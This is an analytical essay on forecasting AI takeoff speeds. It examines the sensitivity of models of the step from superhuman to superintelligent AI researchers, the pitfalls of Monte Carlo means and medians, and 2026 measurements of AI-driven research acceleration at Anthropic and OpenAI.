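Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula for the step from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is short enough to test by hand. It depends on the first gap, which runs from the automated median researcher to SAR. If *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the research stocks before and after that gap, the human-only time from SAR to SIAR is

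*T* = *S*₁ × ((*S*₁/*S*₀)^*k* − 1).

Here *k* is the number of effort doublings in the step divided by the number in the first gap. The base case has a starting stock of 10 years, a first gap of 5 years and a *k* of 2. The calendar times in the table assume the progress multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250, which gives an average pace of 64 times human speed.

| Change to the base case | Human-only time | Calendar time |
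|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 years | 3.5 months |
| First gap of 1 year | 2.3 years | 13 days |
| First gap of 10 years | 60 years | 11 months |
| First gap of 25 years | 394 years | 6.2 years |
| Starting stock of 5 years | 30 years | 5.6 months |
| Starting stock of 20 years | 14 years | 2.6 months |
| *k* of 1 | 7.5 years | 1.4 months |
| *k* of 3 | 36 years | 6.7 months |

The first gap moves the forecast most, mainly because forecasters know so little about it. Doubling either the first gap or *k* raises the human-only time to about 60 years, but the 80% interval for the first gap runs from 1 to 25 years, while the table varies *k* only from 1 to 3. If forecasters could narrow the first gap to between 4 and 6 years, the forecast would range only from 13 to 25 years, and the starting stock would matter about as much as the first gap.

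A *k* of 2 follows from the definition of SIAR and the assumption of constant returns, so changing *k* tests that assumption. Each doubling of effort after SAR brings two-thirds as much improvement as one before SAR if *k* is 3, and twice as much if *k* is 1.

The multiplier affects the forecast less than the first gap does. If SAR's multiplier varies over Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 8 to 139, and SIAR's is always ten times as high, the base case takes 11 months when SAR's multiplier is 8 and 19 days when it is 139. That is a 17-fold range, compared with 170-fold for the first gap.

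### Changing several inputs together

An input that has little effect when varied alone can matter a great deal in combination with another. The next table therefore varies the first gap and the starting stock together, with *k* at 2, and gives the human-only time from SAR to SIAR for each combination.

| First gap | Stock of 5 years | Stock of 10 years | Stock of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 2.2 years |
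| 5 years | 30 years | 19 years | 14 years |
| 10 years | 120 years | 60 years | 38 years |
| 25 years | 1,050 years | 394 years | 183 years |

Varying the assumed stock of research effort hardly changes the forecast if the first gap is 1 year, but changes it almost sixfold if the gap is 25 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland held the stock at 10 years in every run, so they left out the most uncertainty when the first gap is longest.

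An error in the first gap also grows with each later step, because each step starts from the stock that the earlier ones produced. The rising multiplier makes this growth hard to see in the base case, where the last step, from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI), is the shortest and takes seven weeks of calendar time. With a first gap of 25 years, the last step becomes the longest and takes 30 years, even though AI makes research 250 to 2,000 times faster throughout that step.

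### Monte Carlo sampling

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the uncertain inputs at once. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, then draws a value from each and calculates the result, repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* did this with 10,000 samples for Davidson's 2023 model. Because the output can be no better than the input distributions, it also repeated the simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate every task.

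Adding another uncertain input often widens the result less than people expect. If SAR's multiplier varied over its range of 8 to 139 independently of the first gap, the 80% interval for the calendar time from SAR to SIAR would widen from about 170-fold to about 270-fold. Very few runs combine an extremely long gap with an extremely low multiplier, so the larger source of uncertainty accounts for most of the spread.

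This changes when inputs are correlated. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the time from the superhuman coder (SC) to SAR a correlation of 0.8 with the time from the automated median researcher to SAR, which makes sense because the two gaps largely overlap. If the correlation applies to the logarithms of the times, a run in the slowest tenth for one gap has a little over a 50% chance of being in the slowest tenth for the other, compared with 10% if there were no correlation. The median of each gap stays the same, but more runs are slow at every step, which makes very long takeoffs more likely.

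Some inputs move in opposite directions. An SC with unusually good research taste is further past the median researcher and closer to SAR, so the time from the median researcher to SC is longer and the time from SC to SAR is shorter. A simulation that drew these two times independently would overstate the uncertainty about their total.

### Why averages fail

The mean result of a simulation like this one is almost useless. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's lognormal distribution for the first gap, the human-only time from SAR to SIAR has a median of 19 years but a mean of about 1,700 years, and 96% of runs fall below the mean. In calendar time, the median is 3.5 months and the mean is about 27 years.

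Nearly half of that mean comes from the roughly one run in 12,000 in which the first gap is longer than 560 years. A simulation with 10,000 runs might not include any of these runs, so repeating it could give a very different mean. The mean for the step from SIAR to ASI is infinite, because the time grows exponentially with the number of jumps and the probability of a very large number of jumps doesn't fall fast enough to offset that growth.

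The same problem can arise without such strange inputs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements to AI that arrive at random and speed up later research. It proves that the mean time until blow-up is infinite if *r*, the returns to research effort, could be arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even if *r* is certainly above 1, so that blow-up always happens eventually.

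In the smooth version of their model, with their illustrative values, software initially doubles about every 4.5 months. Blow-up takes 17 months if *r* is 1.39, 13 years if *r* is 1.04, and 134 years if *r* is 1.004. A wait ten times as long is only about ten times less likely, so the long waits keep adding to the mean.

The random timing of discoveries adds much less uncertainty than *r* or the length of the first gap. If every parameter is known and each improvement makes software 10% better, Li and colleagues' formulas imply a standard deviation of about 14% of the mean blow-up time. Even if each improvement doubled software quality, the standard deviation would be only 37% of the mean.

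### Medians that hide two outcomes

A median can mislead when progress either takes off or stalls, even though extreme runs don't distort it as they do a mean. In Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of runs produced a lasting acceleration. Suppose every accelerating run reached superintelligence within three years and every other run took at least thirty. The median would be at least thirty years, but if the share of accelerating runs rose from 49% to 51%, the median would drop to three years or less. In a case like this, it is better to give the probability of reaching the milestone within one, three and ten years.

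Tadepalli also measured how much of the uncertainty about acceleration would disappear if an input's true value were known. The calculation uses the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of yes. At a 49% probability of acceleration, the variance is about 0.25. It falls to zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, where none accelerated, and to 0.13 in the fastest fifth, where 85% did.

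Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance on average, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs, because an acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

Subtracting one median from another can also cause confusion. Lifland told Filan that his own median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that outperforms the top human experts (TED-AI) were three years apart, but that the median time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. The table shows how this can happen with three equally likely runs.

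| Run | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Second | 2032 | 2042 | 10 years |
| Third | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 2035 | 1 year |

The two median dates come from different runs, so the three years between them don't describe a typical takeoff.

### Sensitivity of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model's developers also tested which parameters matter most. The date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on assumptions about time horizons. These include how quickly the horizon doubles now, whether later doublings get easier, and how long the horizon must be for coding to be fully automated. The time from the Automated Coder to ASI depends most on the taste slope, which is how much an AI's research taste improves with effective compute.

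The taste slope has such a large effect because a steeper slope means fewer software doublings are needed to reach a given level of taste. Each doubling also raises research effort more, which makes the next one faster. With chips and coding labour fixed and the other parameters at their December 2025 medians, going from SAR to SIAR takes 18.9 software doublings if each one improves taste by 0.2 doublings, and 9.4 if each improves it by 0.4.

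Calendar time falls by a factor of six if software starts out growing at the same rate in both cases. Halving *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, from 0.4 to 0.2 shortens the step by a factor of only about three.

Several other inputs can raise the time from the Automated Coder to ASI above six and a half years, including the ratio between the best and median researchers' taste, the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute, and the speed of research with unlimited coding labour. The last matters largely because it is so uncertain.

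Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing a single parameter moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

A small change in this parameter adds up over many doublings. If an Automated Coder is 15 doublings away, the total work is 15 times that of the first doubling if each is as hard as the last, but only about 8 times if each takes 10% less work than the last. Lifland told Filan that the forecasters expect growth in compute and staff to slow considerably in the 2030s, so a modest delay grows by pushing the remaining work into years when progress is slower.

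In December 2025, Kokotajlo ran a milder version of the test that made every doubling equally hard and left the other inputs unchanged. This moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also using the shorter recent doubling time of about four months brought the date forward to 2030, so the assumption about difficulty matters less if the horizon is already doubling quickly. Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed, because a different trend would also change what a given time horizon means.

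A sensitivity test can also suggest the wrong cause. One user of the model found that making time-horizon doublings harder increased the time between the Automated Coder and ASI from 2.7 years to more than 4, even though the time horizon is supposed to affect only the period before the Automated Coder.

One of the forecasters investigated this by delaying the Automated Coder in two ways. Making each doubling almost as hard as the last moved it to January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. In both cases, ASI followed four years and two months later. The parameter seemed to affect takeoff mainly by delaying its start until compute was growing more slowly, though the forecaster thought it might also change how efficient AI coding was at that point.

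### A simpler model as a check

Kwa's simpler model doesn't use time horizons. Software efficiency *S* grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*),

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents *α* (alpha) and *ζ* (zeta) set the returns to labour and compute. The automated share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as *C* × *S* grows.

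Kwa drew each parameter independently from a range based on other models and on conversations with colleagues. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Two inputs, *β* and the steepness of the automation curve, had a large effect on that date.

Kwa stated the steepness as the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% automation to 73%, which ranged from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Going from 50% to 99% would require about a 1,000-fold increase at the low end of that range and a 240-million-fold increase at the high end. If software improved fivefold a year and compute grew 2.6-fold a year, without any acceleration, these increases would take about 2.7 and 7.5 years respectively.

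Neither *β* nor the automation curve easily delayed the forecast past 2036. A *β* of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, gave a median of 2034. The automation curve pushed the date to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold increase. The balance between labour and compute had little effect because both were growing fast.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. This confidence depends partly on a simulation that draws its inputs independently. A date after 2036 would generally require both a high *β* and slow automation, which independent draws rarely produce together. If some hidden difficulty in AI research makes both more likely, late dates are more probable than in the simulation.

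Kwa spent about 15 hours on the simpler model and didn't put much weight on its exact dates. Checking its output against data from before 2026 would test it only weakly, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. The model also leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy.

### Uncertainty about the equations

Every run of a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same equations, so a mistake in them affects the whole distribution without widening it. One way to look for such mistakes is to replace parts of the model one at a time and see how far the forecast moves.

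The AI Futures Project did this when it compared its December 2025 model with the one *AI 2027* had used to date the superhuman coder. With median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The forecasters divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year | Inputs |
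| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Mostly equations |
| Including compute for experiments | 1 year | Equations |

About three of the five years came from changes to the equations, though the exact split is somewhat arbitrary because the effect of each change can depend on which others the forecaster has already made. Sampling from the old model could not have revealed the effect of changing its equations. Under the new model, the superhuman coder had only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date.

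Comparing models by different people is a better test, as long as the models differ in the assumption being tested. Kwa left out time horizons, research taste and full automation, and still got a date close to the AI Futures Project's. That is some evidence that these features have little effect on the date of automation. But both models use Jones's growth equation, and Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, so their agreement doesn't test whether that equation still holds when AI does most of the research.

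Li and colleagues made a small change with a much larger effect by adding a fixed delay between improving AI and being able to use the improvement in research. With any delay, however short, software no longer becomes infinitely good in finite time, whatever the value of *r*. Varying *r* in the original equation would not reveal this. Progress can still be extremely fast. If *r* is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the number of software doublings achieved so far eventually grows by about 39% every three months.

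Forecasters can't test for errors they haven't thought of, so they sometimes adjust for them by hand. The old model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030, partly to allow for unknown errors. After finding several errors, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. Lifland also adjusted the new model's forecast for the Automated Coder, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

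Lifland also expected unknown errors to make the model's takeoff too fast, but thought the known omissions that made it too slow mattered more. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for the date of coding automation. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better parameter estimates.

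## Checking forecasts against acceleration measured in 2026

If AI will make research five times faster when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives, it should already be making research somewhat faster. Measuring today's speed-up, where possible, is therefore a way to check whether a takeoff forecast predicts progress that is too fast or too slow before its milestones are due.

### Grading AI 2027's early predictions

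*AI 2027* forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made the first check of their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored each numerical prediction by the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so a score of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted. The combined score was about 0.65 in February 2026, and more data had raised it to about 0.75 by July.

The individual scores varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI systems would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Coding time horizons kept up with the path the forecasters had intended, but grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the faster curve they had published by mistake.

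Only one of these predictions is much use for judging the progress multiplier, and it was behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was helping software research about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally assumed it would at the start of the scenario. The prediction was behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025.

In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. The forecasters also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff in the 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

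### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provided a more direct measurement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

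According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

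Different ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The result also depends on models the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in pace before or after it. Adding the newer internal models made that reading hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

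METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify in that model to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. So the 80% applies to the recent pace rather than to all of Anthropic's gains over the year.

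Readers can check the benchmark trend but not the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to estimate the returns to research effort.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Anthropic's estimate provides only limited support for METR's result, because both rely on Anthropic's data.

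### From the pace of progress to the multiplier

METR's figure covers AI progress as a whole, including growth in compute, while the progress multiplier covers only software. If software normally accounts for a share *s* of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, an overall speed-up *v* implies a software speed-up of

1 + (*v* − 1)/*s*.

Doubling overall progress requires software to improve three times as fast if *s* is one-half, and 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two-thirds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same range. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

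Cotra then estimates how much faster researchers must be working. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up that pace requires even more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that researchers are working about 10 times as fast, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported informally.

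The 10 refers to people working ten times faster, as if they had ten days for each calendar day, not to ten times as many researchers.

### Keeping only the simulations that match

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72, to 1 reproduces this figure. They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

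It was also far ahead of their newer model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Instead of building a new model immediately, the forecasters filtered the runs of the existing one:

1. They kept the AI Futures Model and its ranges of possible inputs.
2. For each run, they looked up how much AI was speeding up overall progress in November 2026.
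3. They discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate.
4. They took the dates of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from the remaining runs. The median was February 2027.

This is a form of Bayesian updating. The filter favours combinations of inputs that produce a large speed-up by late 2026, without changing the equations. Those inputs also affect what happens next. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. TasteVal and *TASTE* give mixed evidence on whether real systems were that good.

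Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the dates later. With both conditions, the gain over unaided progress rises from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months. The runs that satisfied only the November condition typically grew faster.

The implied growth rate depends heavily on the May figure. If that figure had been 1.4, the gain would have taken more than seven months to double. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns more generally that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates by a lot, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

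Filtering also works poorly when the model gives the observation a low probability. Fewer than 4% of runs of Kokotajlo's version would reach 1.7 by November. The runs that remain after filtering have inputs from the edges of their ranges, where the forecasters had little reason to choose one shape of distribution over another.

A surprise this large is also evidence against the equations, which the February median assumes are right. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and thought that some unknown better model would have given it a 50% chance. After the observation, the probability that the original model is right falls to about 42%.

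### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also tried several methods that rely less on the model.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
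| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered on the November speed-up | February 2027 |

The first date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. The filtered model gives an earlier date because its AI usually starts with better taste and because it includes the further speed-up from automation along the way. The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among six separate forecasts would be.

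The shape of the curve also matters for the automation data. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research work led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Starting from 1%, a straight line through those figures reaches 90% around November 2027, and an S-shaped curve reaches it around February 2027. Neither date is necessarily the date of SAR, because SAR must match the best human researcher, while "leading" a piece of work may only require being good enough for a person to hand it over.

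The forecasters could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. They considered both its parameter values and its structure, and one of their leading explanations concerned AI coding just short of the Automated Coder level. This is plausible. With software accounting for one-half to two-thirds of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. In the December 2025 equations, automating 90% of coding could raise experiment throughput about 2.2-fold without any improvement in taste. The unexpected acceleration may therefore reflect early coding automation, which would make it much weaker evidence of how fast taste is improving.

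All the forecasters nevertheless expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare models by how well they predict unseen text after pretraining. The usual measure is the loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve.

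OpenAI released this measure, taken on code from its own codebase, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect a slowdown, because each doubling of compute normally reduces the loss by less than the one before.

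A sevenfold change in this slope does not mean a progress multiplier of 7. The earlier slope was close to zero, so a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. If the loss had earlier been falling by 0.06 a year, the same recent improvement would count as a 2.6-fold acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training.

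*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve, lists the omission of reinforcement learning as a limitation of loss as a measure.

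In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) proposed an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the default explanation that others must improve on.

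If that is right, the recent slope reflects a backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has worked through it. If AI is now finding the improvements, the loss should keep falling quickly. Nine months of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The measurements may also be off, because OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small and its newer models split text into different units. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

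Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that predicts text better might gain less from writing a longer solution, so its test scores would improve less than its loss.

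### How much faster researchers are working

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed position within weeks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that both the 80% figure and the reported productivity gains are too high.

One objection concerns compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute as well, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

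(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Doubling experiment compute makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, the figure reported in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). In that analysis, accounting for growth in experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

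The progress multiplier holds compute fixed, so it excludes gains from extra compute, even if AI indirectly made that compute worth buying. Attributing those gains to AI may be fair when assigning credit, but a forecaster who puts the whole 1.7 into a model that also simulates growing compute could count the effect of the same chips twice.

The second objection concerns labour. Tadepalli had earlier found that people working seven times faster would be enough to explain a speed-up of about 1.6. But in Greenblatt's model, a company with that advantage would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its AI. If output rises with the square root of headcount, the company would also rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, since 1/7² is about 2%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

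OpenAI asked its researchers how much compute or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Both answers imply that people work about 1.3 times faster with the latest AI (0.7^(0.45/0.55) is 1/1.34 for compute, and 0.6^0.5 is 1/1.29 for headcount). Tadepalli says this makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but expects the true uplift to be higher.

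Anthropic's figure of 12 times isn't quite comparable with the OpenAI result, because the OpenAI question excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the companies may also differ. Even so, two ways of asking researchers about the same thing produced answers roughly ten times apart.

The amount of AI labour doesn't show which answer is closer. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. If an agent workday were as productive as a human one, total labour would be 6.7 times human labour alone, but much of the agents' effort may go into duplicated work or failed attempts.

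### What a faster pace can identify

The measured pace most directly informs estimates of the progress multiplier for today's AI. To learn about the returns to research effort, forecasters also need to know how much effort produced that pace.

Suppose software would triple every year without AI, and AI makes it improve 2.5 times as fast for a year. By the end of the year, software is 5.2 times better than it would otherwise have been, which makes further improvements harder to find. In Jones's growth equation, research effort must then be 2.5 × 5.2^*β* times what it would have been without AI. That is 4.2 times as much effort with the AI Futures Model's *β* of 0.315, or 13 times as much with a *β* of 1.

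The same benchmark trend is therefore consistent with ideas running out slowly or quickly. An accurate measurement of research effort could show which is happening, but estimates of how much faster researchers work range from 1.3 to 12 times. Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might help settle the question. Another year of data might also help, because the speedup from a one-off gain in effort fades as easy ideas run out, while the speedup from a growing gain does not.

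Data from 2026 provide much less information about how much work the steps beyond human level require. Two forecasters could agree that AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times today, while one thinks the step from SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) requires 19 years of human work and the other thinks it requires 400. The AECI scores would not favour either estimate. Tadepalli makes a similar point about the step from SAR to TED-AI, which might depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research.

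Filtering the simulations changes the dates of these later milestones because the model assumes one taste slope for the whole range of skill. A run in which taste improves quickly up to the level of the median researcher also has it improving quickly past the level of the best one. If progress slows once AI has no better human examples to learn from, the filter would still keep the same runs, and their dates for the later milestones would be too early.
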